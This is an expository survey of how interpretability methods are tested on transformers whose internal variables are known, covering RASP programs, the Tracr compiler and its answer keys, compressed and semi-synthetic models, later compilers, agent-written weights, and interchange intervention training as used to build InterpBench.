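# Testing interpretability methods on programs whose internal variables are known

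## What is tested, and what it means to know a network's internal variables

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern the arithmetic, so the people who build a network usually cannot say what it computes along the way. Interpretability research tries to find out. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare the mechanistic branch of this research to recovering readable source code from a compiled binary. Researchers now have many methods for this, but it is hard to tell whether the results are right, because nobody has a correct description of an ordinary trained network's computation to compare them with.

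One way to test an interpretability method is to write a program, build or train a network to follow it, run the method on the network, and compare the result with the program. Ground truth here means what the tester knows about the network's computation because the network was made to follow that program. An internal variable is a quantity the program computes between input and output, such as whether a token is an x. A component is one unit of the method's output.

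### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in these tests are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input.

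A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one number inside the network changes slightly. Training uses gradients to decide which way to adjust each parameter, but they are also informative after training. If one step of the network multiplies a weight *w* by an activation *a*, the gradient of the product with respect to *w* is *a*, so changing *w* has no effect on inputs where *a* is zero. The gradients with respect to the parameters therefore differ from input to input, and these differences give clues about which parameters the network uses on which inputs.

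At every token position the transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ as two additions, leaving aside a rescaling step that many transformers include:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

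Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream after the previous layer. The stream at any depth is thus the embedding of the input tokens plus everything the layers have added so far.

The term $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ stands for several attention heads that run in parallel. A head moves information between positions. It computes a query vector and a key vector at each position. The better one position's query matches another's key, the more weight the first gives the second. The weights at each position sum to one. The head adds to the stream a weighted average of what it reads at the other positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each entry of the vector between the two matrices is a neuron.

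In superposition, a network stores more features than the residual stream has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, rather than giving each variable its own dimension. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is on at strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. The network therefore reads all three features correctly as long as only one is on. When two are on together, they interfere, and each reads as 0.5. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, because the neurons it predicts, which respond to several unrelated concepts, can also arise in other ways.

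### Why an ordinary network has no answer key

The label given to a component of a language model can be wrong even if it fits all the sentences on which the component is strongest. If those sentences all have plural subjects, "plural subject" is a plausible label, but the component may follow some other property that usually accompanies plural subjects, or the network may compute whether the subject is plural and never use the result. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists this among the field's main difficulties, along with the lack of accepted measures of whether an explanation is faithful. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, make the same complaint about particular methods. They note that nobody can tell whether the features a method extracts from a model's activations are units of the computation or products of the extraction, and that nobody knows the true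 circuit, the subset of parts and connections that carries out a task.

Some checks can be run without knowing the network's internal variables. A tester can scramble the network's weights and run the method again. If the explanation comes out the same, it explains nothing about the network, a point that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes from earlier work on image classifiers. This test catches only the worst methods. A more demanding check keeps the proposed circuit, replaces the signals from the rest of the network, and measures how much of the original output is preserved. But the replacement also changes the circuit's inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the usual score for this check is sometimes higher for the worse of two equally large circuits, and in some cases ranks such a circuit above the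 known mechanism.

Even a perfect score can leave open which variables a network computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit in it, and they found 85 that compute XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. They then counted the ways to assign a logic gate to each neuron in a circuit that were consistent with its activations, and found about 536 per circuit on average.

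They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. Their test was the interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input while replacing an internal value with the one it takes on another input. If the neurons hold the intermediate value, the output should change exactly as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to neurons that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

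Wider networks had more explanations, and no network in the larger experiment had exactly one circuit explanation. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer, which suggests that spare capacity accounts for some of the extra explanations. These are toy networks, so the counts are a poor guide to how many explanations to expect in a language model. But they do show that an explanation can pass the checks without being the algorithm the network uses.

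Méloux and colleagues allow that this may not matter to someone who wants an explanation only to predict or control a network, but it matters a good deal for judging methods. When a network is built from a known program, the tester counts the reading that matches the program as correct, because that is the algorithm that went into the weights. The same network may also admit other consistent readings. A method that returns one of those fails the test, even though its description of the network may be true.

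It is also unclear what success on a known program would prove. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) remarks in a footnote that one must first accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist at all in non-toy networks. If they do not, a perfect result shows that a method can find clean structure where someone put it, but not what the method finds in other networks.

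### RASP, a language for known programs

A program is easier to put into a transformer if it is written in steps that a transformer can carry out. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a language for writing programs this way, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which has two kinds of variable and two kinds of instruction.

The first kind of variable is the sequence operation, or s-op, which holds one value per token position. The two built-in s-ops are `tokens`, which holds the input itself, and `indices`, which holds the positions counted from zero. On the input "hey", `indices` is [0, 1, 2]. The second kind is the selector, a square table of ones and zeros that records which positions each position draws on.

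An elementwise instruction computes a new s-op from existing ones, one position at a time. For example, `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3] on "hey". Only a select-aggregate instruction can move information between positions. First, `select` compares every key in a sequence of keys with every query in a sequence of queries, using a given yes-or-no comparison, and stores the results in a selector. Then `aggregate` takes the selector and an s-op and, for each position, averages the s-op's values at the positions selected for it.

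*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Its main example is a three-line program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are x's.

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Take the input "xax". The first line is elementwise and gives `is_x` = [1, 0, 1]. The second builds the selector by asking of every pair whether the key's index is at most the query's index:

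| | key 0 | key 1 | key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| query 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| query 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| query 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third line averages `is_x` over the positions selected in each row. Row 0 selects only the value 1, so the average is 1. Row 1 selects 1 and 0, which average to 1/2. Row 2 selects 1, 0 and 1, which average to 2/3. The output is [1, 1/2, 2/3]. If the comparison had been "less than", the first row would have been empty. RASP outputs 0 where a selector selects nothing, so the output would have been [0, 1, 1/2].

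The s-ops correspond roughly to the contents of the network's residual stream, elementwise instructions to MLP layers, selectors to the pattern of attention weights, and a select-aggregate pair to an attention head. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

These tests are limited to tasks that somebody can write a program for. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, and its standard examples are tasks like counting, sorting and checking brackets. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) compile another language, which they designed, into a modified transformer that fills in symbolic templates. They can state what every neuron and connection contributes, but their task is also far from ordinary text.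 Korznikov and colleagues object to hand-crafted test tasks because it is unclear how results on them carry over to models of natural language.

### Values, places and readers

Knowing an internal variable can mean knowing its values, where the network stores it, or which later steps read it. In the program above, for example, `is_x` has the values 1, 0, 1 on the input "xax", and a tester can likewise know its values on any other input. The network stores `is_x` along a direction in the residual stream, and the only later step that reads it is the attention head that computes `frac_prevs`.

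A variable's values do not determine where the network stores it or which later steps read it. If the only tokens are x and a, then "is an x" and "is not an a" have the same values on every input, so a program that computed both could distinguish them only by where they are stored or what reads them. A network can also hold a variable that no later step reads. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations, would easily find this variable, but changing it would not affect the output. The labels for a variable's values are also arbitrary. Méloux and colleagues treat an interpretation with 0 and 1 swapped as the same interpretation, and a fair score has to allow for such relabeling.

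The main families of methods are meant to identify different parts of this knowledge. Factorisations, such as the factorisation of parameter gradients in *NPEFF* (Matena and Raffel, 2023), give each component a strength on every input and a direction among the parameters. These are meant to identify something close to a variable's values and the place where the network computes it. Weight decompositions, such as the one introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), split the parameters into a sum of mechanisms, only a few of which are needed for each input. They are mainly meant to identify places, in the weights rather than the activations. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. They are meant to identify the values of variables and the directions that store them, but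 not the readers. Circuit discovery is meant to identify the readers by finding which parts of the network pass information to which others. A person must then work out what that information is.

So no single score suits all four. A sparse autoencoder that finds `is_x` has succeeded even if it doesn't show that an attention head uses the variable.

### The order of a test

Whatever the method, a test runs through the same steps.

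1. Obtain the network. The tester either compiles the program into weights, which gives a compiled model, or uses gradient descent to train a network to follow the program internally, which gives a semi-synthetic model. Either way the network's outputs have to agree with the program's before anything else is worth doing.
2. List the true variables, with their values on the test inputs and, where the method claims them, their places and readers. For the program above the list holds `tokens`, `indices`, `is_x`, the selector `prevs` and `frac_prevs`. Whether plain copies of the input should count as discoveries is best decided now.
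3. Run the method without showing it the list. Most methods have settings, such as the number of components, and most need a person to put names to what comes out. Someone who has seen the answers can steer both.
4. Score the match between components and variables, by a rule chosen in advance.
5. Diagnose whatever does not match. The method may have missed a variable that was there to find. But the test inputs may also be at fault: if none of them contains an x, `is_x` is 0 throughout, and no method that works from those inputs could tell it from a constant.

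## Compiling a program into a transformer

A compiler sets every weight by rule, so a tester can trace each non-zero weight back to an operation in the program. Tracr, Lindner and colleagues' compiler for RASP, produces a standard decoder-only transformer but without layer normalisation, the rescaling step that most transformers apply before each layer.

Tracr accepts a slightly restricted form of RASP. The programmer must declare each s-op categorical or numerical. A categorical variable gets one dimension of the residual stream per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension of the current value and 0 in the others (a one-hot code). A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds the number. The keys and queries of an attention head must be categorical, while averaging over several positions only makes sense for numbers.

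Every input must also start with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, so that an attention head's weight can go harmlessly to that token when a selector's row is empty.

Finally, Tracr rejects most selectors that combine two others with "and" or "or". Adding the attention scores of two selectors gives 2 where both hold and 1 where only one does. The softmax function, which turns scores into weights, exaggerates this difference, so an "or" built this way would ignore the positions that score 1. A programmer can get around this by first computing a variable whose values are pairs, but pairing two ten-valued variables takes 100 dimensions.

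### The six steps

1. Build a graph of the program. Each operation becomes a node, with `tokens` and `indices` as the sources and the output as the end point. In the `frac_prevs` program, `tokens` feeds `is_x`, and then `is_x` and `indices` feed `frac_prevs`.
2. Work out the possible values of each node. The vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite, so every variable has a finite set of values. If inputs have at most three tokens, for example, `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
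3. Translate each node separately into an MLP block or an attention head. For categorical variables the MLP block is a lookup table. For numerical ones it sorts the input into buckets and gives each bucket an output value.
4. Assign the blocks to layers. A block has to come after the blocks it depends on, and attention layers alternate with MLP layers. Tracr uses rules of thumb here, so the network is correct but sometimes larger than it needs to be.
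5. Construct the residual stream. Each variable gets its own dimensions, at right angles to everyone else's, through the whole depth of the network, even if only one layer uses them.
6. Write the weight matrices. Until this step the network exists in Craft, an intermediate language in which every dimension has a name. Tracr now merges the blocks that share a layer and fills in the numbers.

### The frac_prevs network

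Lindner and colleagues compile `frac_prevs` into a network with a 14-dimensional residual stream. The input embeddings take up 12 of the dimensions.

| Dimensions | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `indices:0` to `indices:4` | 5 | position, one-hot |
| `tokens:a`, `tokens:b`, `tokens:c`, `tokens:x` | 4 | input token, one-hot |
| `tokens:bos`, `tokens:pad` | 2 | BOS and padding |
| `one` | 1 | always 1 |
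| `is_x` | 1 | 1 if the token is an x, otherwise 0 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | the output |

The network has four layers: attention, MLP, attention, MLP. The first attention layer does nothing, because the architecture starts with attention but computing `is_x` takes an MLP layer. The first MLP layer computes `is_x`, and the second attention layer computes `frac_prevs`, which finishes the program. The last MLP layer also does nothing and is there only because every attention layer comes with one.

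When the input is "xacx", preceded by BOS, the embedding of the a has a 1 in `tokens:a`, `indices:1` and `one`, and 0 everywhere else. The first attention layer changes nothing. The first MLP layer looks up each token and writes 1 into `is_x` at the two x's.

The second attention layer has to give equal weight to every position up to the current one. To build the layer's scores, Tracr makes a matrix with a 1 for every pair of indices that the selector `prevs` allows, adds a score of 1/2 for BOS, and then multiplies everything by 100. The scores at the c, whose index is 2, are as follows.

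| | BOS | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| score | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| attention weight | ≈ 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | ≈ 0 |

The softmax makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. BOS therefore gets about $e^{-50}$ times the weight of a selected token, which is less than $10^{-21}$. If the selector had selected no tokens, all the other scores would have been 0 and BOS would have received almost all the weight. The head averages `is_x` with these weights and writes (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3 into `frac_prevs`. The output for the whole input is [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2].

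The matrix that produces these scores is sparse. It compares all 14 dimensions at one position with all 14 at another, so it has 196 entries. Of these, 15 encode the allowed pairs of indices, one encodes the score for BOS, and the other 180 are zero.

### Reading off the answer key

Because Tracr labels the dimensions, most of the answer key is available without extra work. For `is_x`, the key contains the variable's values (1, 0, 0, 1 on "xacx"), its location (its own dimension), the layer that writes it (the first MLP) and the layer that reads it (the second attention layer). *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces *AgenticInterpBench*, a set of tasks that similarly uses RASP source code to assign a role to each of 163 components in 84 circuits.

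The source code and the weights do not always contain the same variables, because Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations. If a program computes `y = 3 * indices` and then `z = y + 1`, and nothing else uses `y`, Tracr gives the network one table that maps `indices` directly to `z`. The weights do not contain `y`, so an interpretability method that fails to find it has not made a mistake.

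*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024), a collection of compiled programs, contains a more extreme case. Its primality test is a Python function that tries one divisor after another, applied to each token by a single elementwise operation. Tracr uses only the function's output for each possible token, so the compiled network contains a table of answers and no trial division. The loop in the Python code therefore can't serve as ground truth for what the network computes internally.

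The weights can also encode variables that don't appear in the code. RASP has an operation called `selector_width`, which counts the ones in each row of a selector. The sorting program uses it to count how many tokens are smaller than each token, which gives that token's position in the sorted sequence. Tracr computes the width *w* in two layers. The attention head gives BOS the same score as a selected token, so BOS receives a weight of 1/(1 + *w*), which the head writes into the residual stream. The next MLP layer then recovers *w* from this weight. On the input [3, 1, 2], the widths are 2, 0 and 1, and the head's outputs are 1/3, 1 and 1/2. A method that returned a component with these output values would be right about the network, even though the program has no such variable.

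Other differences are smaller. The selector `prevs` never appears in the residual stream, because it exists only as a pattern of attention weights. Tracr's estimate of a variable's possible values sometimes includes values that never occur, and the dimensions for those values are zero on every input. After the first MLP layer, the dimensions `tokens:x` and `is_x` hold the same numbers.

The list of true variables should therefore come from the compiled network, with the source code as a guide to what they mean. The list should also record how each variable is encoded. A categorical variable with ten values occupies ten directions, so a method that returns ten components for it has described the weights correctly, even though they represent a single variable in the program.

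### How compiled weights differ from learned ones

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) compared a compiled `frac_prevs` network with one trained on the same task by gradient descent. Their weight distributions look very different. Most of the compiled network's weights and activations are zero, none of its features are in superposition, and it uses only a small part of its activations for the task.

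Compiled networks are easier to read than trained ones. Each variable lies along the coordinate axes of the residual stream, so a person can often find it by looking at the activations. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the axes if a test needs to hide this alignment. A method that only reports individual coordinates would then fail, but the variables would still be at right angles to one another.

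Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, showed how regular these weights are. They compiled a large set of generated RASP programs with Tracr and trained a model to recover each program from its weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the original programs. This is an impressive result for decompiling Tracr, but the model probably did so well largely because one compiler generated all the weights in the same few ways.

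The computation is also simpler than a language model's. Each compiled network does one task, its attention heads either select a position or ignore it, and its output is a definite answer. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, and many of its parts work by slightly raising or lowering the probabilities of particular tokens.

Researchers disagree about what a method's failure on a compiled network would mean. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret Tracr's, so compiled models are a fair test even if they are a poor place to develop methods. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious, because some methods might depend on properties that real models have and compiled ones lack. This seems right for methods with settings tuned to dense, noisy activations, since their failure may only show that the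 settings don't suit a network full of zeros. Researchers disagree less about success. Lindner and colleagues call it a minimum bar, and Thurnherr and Scheurer accept that a method may interpret Tracr's weights and still fail on learned ones.

### Squeezing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by forcing the variables into fewer dimensions. They took a compiled network with a *D*-dimensional residual stream and trained a single matrix *W* to map it into a smaller space of *d* dimensions. Every layer reads from the small space and writes to it through *W*. All the other weights stay frozen. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over inputs *x*:

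$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{out}}(W,x)+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{layer}}(W,x)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{layer}}(W,x)=\sum_i\big(h_i(x)-\hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2$$

The first term penalises differences between the final outputs of the two networks, using cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical ones. The second term compares the output $h_i$ of each layer in the original network with the output $\hat h_{W,i}$ of the same layer in the compressed network. It is meant to keep the compressed network using the same algorithm as the original.

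For `frac_prevs`, the stream could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance, but performance suffered with fewer than 6. Lindner and colleagues examined how a version with 8 dimensions stored the original 14. The variables the task needs, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly kept their own dimensions. The compressed network dropped `tokens:a`, `tokens:b` and `tokens:c`, which don't affect the answer. It stored the position indices in superposition, which fits earlier work on toy models, since only one index is on at any position. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions of greatest variance, did not single out the variables the task needs.

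The variables `tokens:x` and `is_x` shared part of their space, apparently because they carry almost the same information. Variables in a multi-step program often depend on each other like this, whereas features in simple toy models are usually independent.

The results for the sorting program were less encouraging for using compressed networks as tests. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original compiled network's, where 1 means they point the same way. Most of the discrepancy came from `target_pos`, the variable that holds the position each token should move to. The compiled network stores it as a one-hot code, while the compressed network seems to store it as a number along a single dimension.

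So even with every other weight frozen and a loss term meant to preserve each layer, training changed how the network represented a variable. The original labels no longer describe such a network exactly, and scoring against them would penalize a method that correctly found a single direction for `target_pos`. Gupta and colleagues add that compression doesn't change the network's structure, so a layer that did nothing before still does nothing. They instead train a semi-synthetic model from the compiled one.

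### Where the programs come from

One or two programs are too few to test a method well, but RASP programs are slow to write, partly because the language lacks ordinary loops. Some researchers write their own test program, as Matena and Raffel did with an entailment task for NPEFF. Thurnherr and Scheurer instead tried to get language models to write a collection of programs.

They chose 121 algorithms and gave GPT-4 a description of each. A program had to pass five checks:

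- it runs without errors;
- it gives the right answers on 1,000 inputs;
- it passes Tracr's own validator, which catches certain programs that don't translate into equivalent weights;
- it compiles;
- the compiled transformer gives the right answers on the same 1,000 inputs.

The last three checks matter because a correct RASP program can still become an incorrect network. The model got 49 programs right, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand.

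They then set 20 programs aside as examples for the prompt and tested several language models on the other 101. GPT-4-turbo did best, getting 57 right with five attempts at each. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. Its successes were mostly easy programs, so its score fell to 0.29 out of 1 when each program was weighted by its number of RASP functions. These results are for 2024 models, and they reflect how little RASP was in those models' training data more than what a current model could do.

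The finished collection is useful, but its programs vary in size and in how well they test interpretability methods. Most use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, though the longest uses 43, and the largest network has 2.7 million parameters. About forty of the algorithms process each token separately, for example by taking its square root or checking whether it is prime. Tracr can turn any of these into a single lookup table, which leaves almost no intermediate steps for a method to find. Programs that sort, count or compare positions are much better tests.

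Programs can also fail during further processing. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to train a semi-synthetic model for each of 30 candidate programs from TracrBench. One program did not compile within the time limit, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight usable networks.

Several programs for the same task can be more informative than one program for each of several tasks. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list first, and two count to detect duplicates. They compiled the programs and derived 100 networks from each, all at least 96% accurate. Since the networks agree on almost every answer, a method can distinguish the sorting networks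 from the counting ones only by using information about their internal variables. Sun and Toneva's own method, which compares internal representations without interpreting them, separated the two groups.

### Later compilers

In Tracr, a function of *N* categorical variables with *K* values each needs a lookup table with *K*<sup>*N*</sup> entries. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) avoids such large tables with a language in which an MLP layer carries out a list of rules. Each rule sets one variable to a new value when certain other variables have certain values, and any variable that no rule changes stays as it was. The compiled MLP needs roughly one neuron per rule. The paper's program for SCAN, a benchmark in which commands like "jump twice" become sequences of actions, has more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of variable values, but it compiles into an MLP with fewer than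 2,000 hidden dimensions.

ALTA also has loops, because the compiled network applies the same layer repeatedly. One of its programs computes parity, meaning whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The variable `parity` starts as the input, with only the first position marked as done. In each pass, the next position combines its own bit with the finished result on its left. On [1, 0, 1], `parity` becomes [1, 1, 1] and then [1, 1, 0]. In a Tracr network, a variable keeps its value once a layer has written it, but in this program the same dimensions hold different values after each pass, so an answer key has to give the pass as well as the variable.

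ALTA networks lack layer normalisation too, and Shaw and colleagues warn that they may not resemble learned ones. In their parity experiments, they trained several transformer variants in the ordinary way. All of them behaved more like a program that adds up the ones and then looks up whether the total is odd, and none behaved like the step-by-step program. They also failed on inputs with more ones than they had seen in training. A compiler can therefore produce a network whose algorithm ordinary training would be unlikely to find, even on a task that both compiled and trained networks can do.

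*Tracr-Injection* (2025) instead trains a pretrained language model to take on the representations of a Tracr program. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, writes circuits into pretrained models without any training. This is difficult because current models break several of Tracr's assumptions. They have no bias terms in their MLP layers, encode relative rather than absolute positions, and normalise the residual stream before each layer. Normalisation multiplies every stored number by a factor that varies more than 250-fold and is unknown at compile time. Sah therefore stores a reference value next to each variable. Normalisation multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and later layers can recover it.

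With these circuits, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B got 99.17% of six-digit arithmetic problems right and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B got all of them. Sah's aim is reliable arithmetic, but the method also puts a known circuit inside a working language model, which Tracr cannot do. It would probably be too easy a test for interpretability methods, because the circuit sits in extra dimensions that Sah adds to the residual stream and so doesn't overlap with anything the model learned.

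In 2026 researchers also began to have language models write network weights directly, without a compiler. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used agents that could run and revise their networks but not train them. On 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting, multiplication and edit distance, all 26 runs with Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100% accuracy on hidden test inputs. The agents mostly translated known algorithms into weights. For example, the network for the greatest common divisor of *A* and *B* repeats one block of three ReLU neurons 1,000 times, each time replacing the pair with |*A* − *B*| and min(*A*, *B*). The smallest fully accurate networks had a median of only 166 parameters.

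Writing a network's weights still takes a strong language model. In *WeightBench* by Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), which scores such work from 0 to 1, Opus 5.5 averaged 0.829 on writing networks from scratch, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 averaged 0.369. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) found that the networks language models write for unpublished games are "programs in network form", and suggests that the model first works out a symbolic solution and then expresses it in weights.

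If so, these networks could greatly increase the supply of test cases, but their answer keys are less certain than a compiler's. Tracr's labels follow from how it builds the network, whereas an agent's description of its own network could be wrong or incomplete. Mehta and colleagues checked the descriptions by asking a fresh agent to rebuild each network from a description of at most 200 words. For the algorithmic tasks, the rebuilt networks were all fully accurate and averaged 1.74 times the size of the originals, compared with 2,043 times for networks built without a description. This is good evidence that the descriptions convey the algorithm. Before using one of these networks to grade a method, a tester would still have to work out which dimension holds which variable and confirm it by intervening on the network.

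## Training a network to follow a given program

Ordinary training produces more realistic weights than a compiler does, but it optimizes only for correct outputs, so the network may learn any algorithm that produces them. To make a semi-synthetic model, researchers also use interchange interventions to train the network's internal values.

### Swapping a value between two runs

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose a program adds three numbers in two steps, first *s* = *a* + *b* and then *d* = *s* + *c*. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (10, 20, 30).

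1. Run the program on the source and record *s*, which is 30.
2. Run the program on the base, but replace *s*, which would have been 3, with 30.
3. Let the program finish. It adds the base's *c* and returns 33.

The same steps work on a network. To test whether an attention head holds *s*, a tester records the head's output on the source, writes it into the run on the base, and reads the final answer. If the head holds *s* and the later layers use it as the program does, the answer is 33. A network that adds *b* and *c* first gives the same sums on ordinary inputs, but if the head held *b* + *c*, the tester would copy over 50 and the answer would be 51. In *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use three-number addition to explain why a program with the right outputs can still be the wrong description of a network.

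### From a test to a training method

Geiger, Wu and colleagues turned this test into a training method called interchange intervention training (IIT) in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). They wanted networks to generalise better by following a sensible procedure, but the method also produces networks with known internal variables.

Before training, the researcher chooses which nodes of the network will stand for which variables of the program. In the transformers below, a node is an attention head or an MLP block. Each training step picks a base *b*, a source *s* and a variable $V^H$, makes the same swap in the program and in the network, and penalises any difference between the two outputs:

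$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}}=\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^H,b,s,V^H),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^L,b,s,\Pi(V^H))\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^H$ is the program, $\mathcal{M}^L$ is the network, and $\Pi(V^H)$ is the set of nodes that stand for $V^H$. IntInv gives the output on the base input when the chosen variable or nodes are set to the values they take on the source input. Loss is an error measure such as cross-entropy or squared error. The error signal flows back through both the base and source runs, so training adjusts how the network computes the variable's value as well as how it uses it.

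Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network for the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units compute

$$h_1=0.45x_1+0.05x_2,\qquad h_2=0.05x_1+0.5x_2,$$

and the network answers "true" if $h_1+h_2$ is greater than 1. It gets all four inputs right. The first unit should stand for $x_1$ and the second for $x_2$. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and swap in the first unit's value. The program has a 1 from the source and a 1 from the base, so it returns "true". The network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95, and returns "false".

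The network's output differs from the program's on 6 of the 32 possible swaps, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the two outputs match, is 81.25%. One training update raises the weights enough to bring IIA to 100% without changing the answers on ordinary inputs. Ordinary training would not have favored this change, because no single input produces the pair of values 0.45 and 0.5.

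### What IIT leaves out

IIT never intervenes on nodes that correspond to nothing in the program. Gupta and colleagues, who built the InterpBench collection, illustrate the problem using a three-node network that should compute 3*x* + 2. Only one of the nodes belongs to the circuit.

This can go wrong if the mapped node computes 3*x* + 2, the second node *x* and the third −*x*, and the network outputs the sum of all three. The output is always right. With 1 as the base and 4 as the source, swapping the mapped node's value gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the program requires. The same holds for any other pair, so the IIT loss is zero. But swapping only the second node's value gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5, so the second node affects the output even though it isn't in the answer key.

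Strict IIT (SIIT), which Gupta and colleagues introduced, adds a strictness loss to prevent this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{strict}}=\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^L,b,s,V^L)\big)$$

Here $V^L$ is a node with no counterpart in the program, and $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base. Swapping such a node should not change the output, so the loss penalises the 8 in the example. A third term, the behaviour loss, compares the network's ordinary output with the correct answer. The original algorithm updates the weights three times for each batch, once for each loss.

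An unmapped node can still contribute a constant. If the mapped node computes 3*x* and an unmapped one always outputs 2, all three losses are zero, because the unmapped node has the same value on every source. Part of the computation then happens outside the circuit, and no interchange intervention can reveal it.

### How InterpBench was built

InterpBench has 86 models. By Gupta and colleagues' count, 85 follow RASP programs compiled with Tracr and one follows a circuit from the interpretability literature. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs from a few examples, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 of the Tracr-based models and the literature-based one in detail, and added the other 69 later.

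For each program, the compiled network serves as the high-level model, and a new transformer learns to match it. The new transformer has up to four attention heads per layer, whereas compiled networks usually have one or two, so some heads can stay outside the circuit. Each new head has half the internal dimension of a compiled head. The width of the residual stream equals the combined dimension of the heads in a layer, and the MLP blocks are four times as wide as the stream. Each compiled head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each compiled MLP block corresponds to the MLP block in that layer.

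Each task has 20,000 to 120,000 random training inputs, and the compiled network supplies the correct answers. A separate validation set is a fifth as large. The 16 main models were trained until they reached 100% on the validation set for both IIA and strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA). SIIA is the share of swaps of unmapped nodes that leave the output unchanged. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

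The literature-based model does indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had proposed a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Gupta and colleagues wrote a simplified version with three steps. The first finds the position of a repeated name, the second passes on the identity of the name to suppress, and the third raises the scores of all the other names. Their transformer has six layers with four heads each, and each step corresponds to a whole layer. *MIB* (2025), a larger benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a new model trained on the same circuit at the same size. The final training run took 70 hours on an H100, a much faster card.

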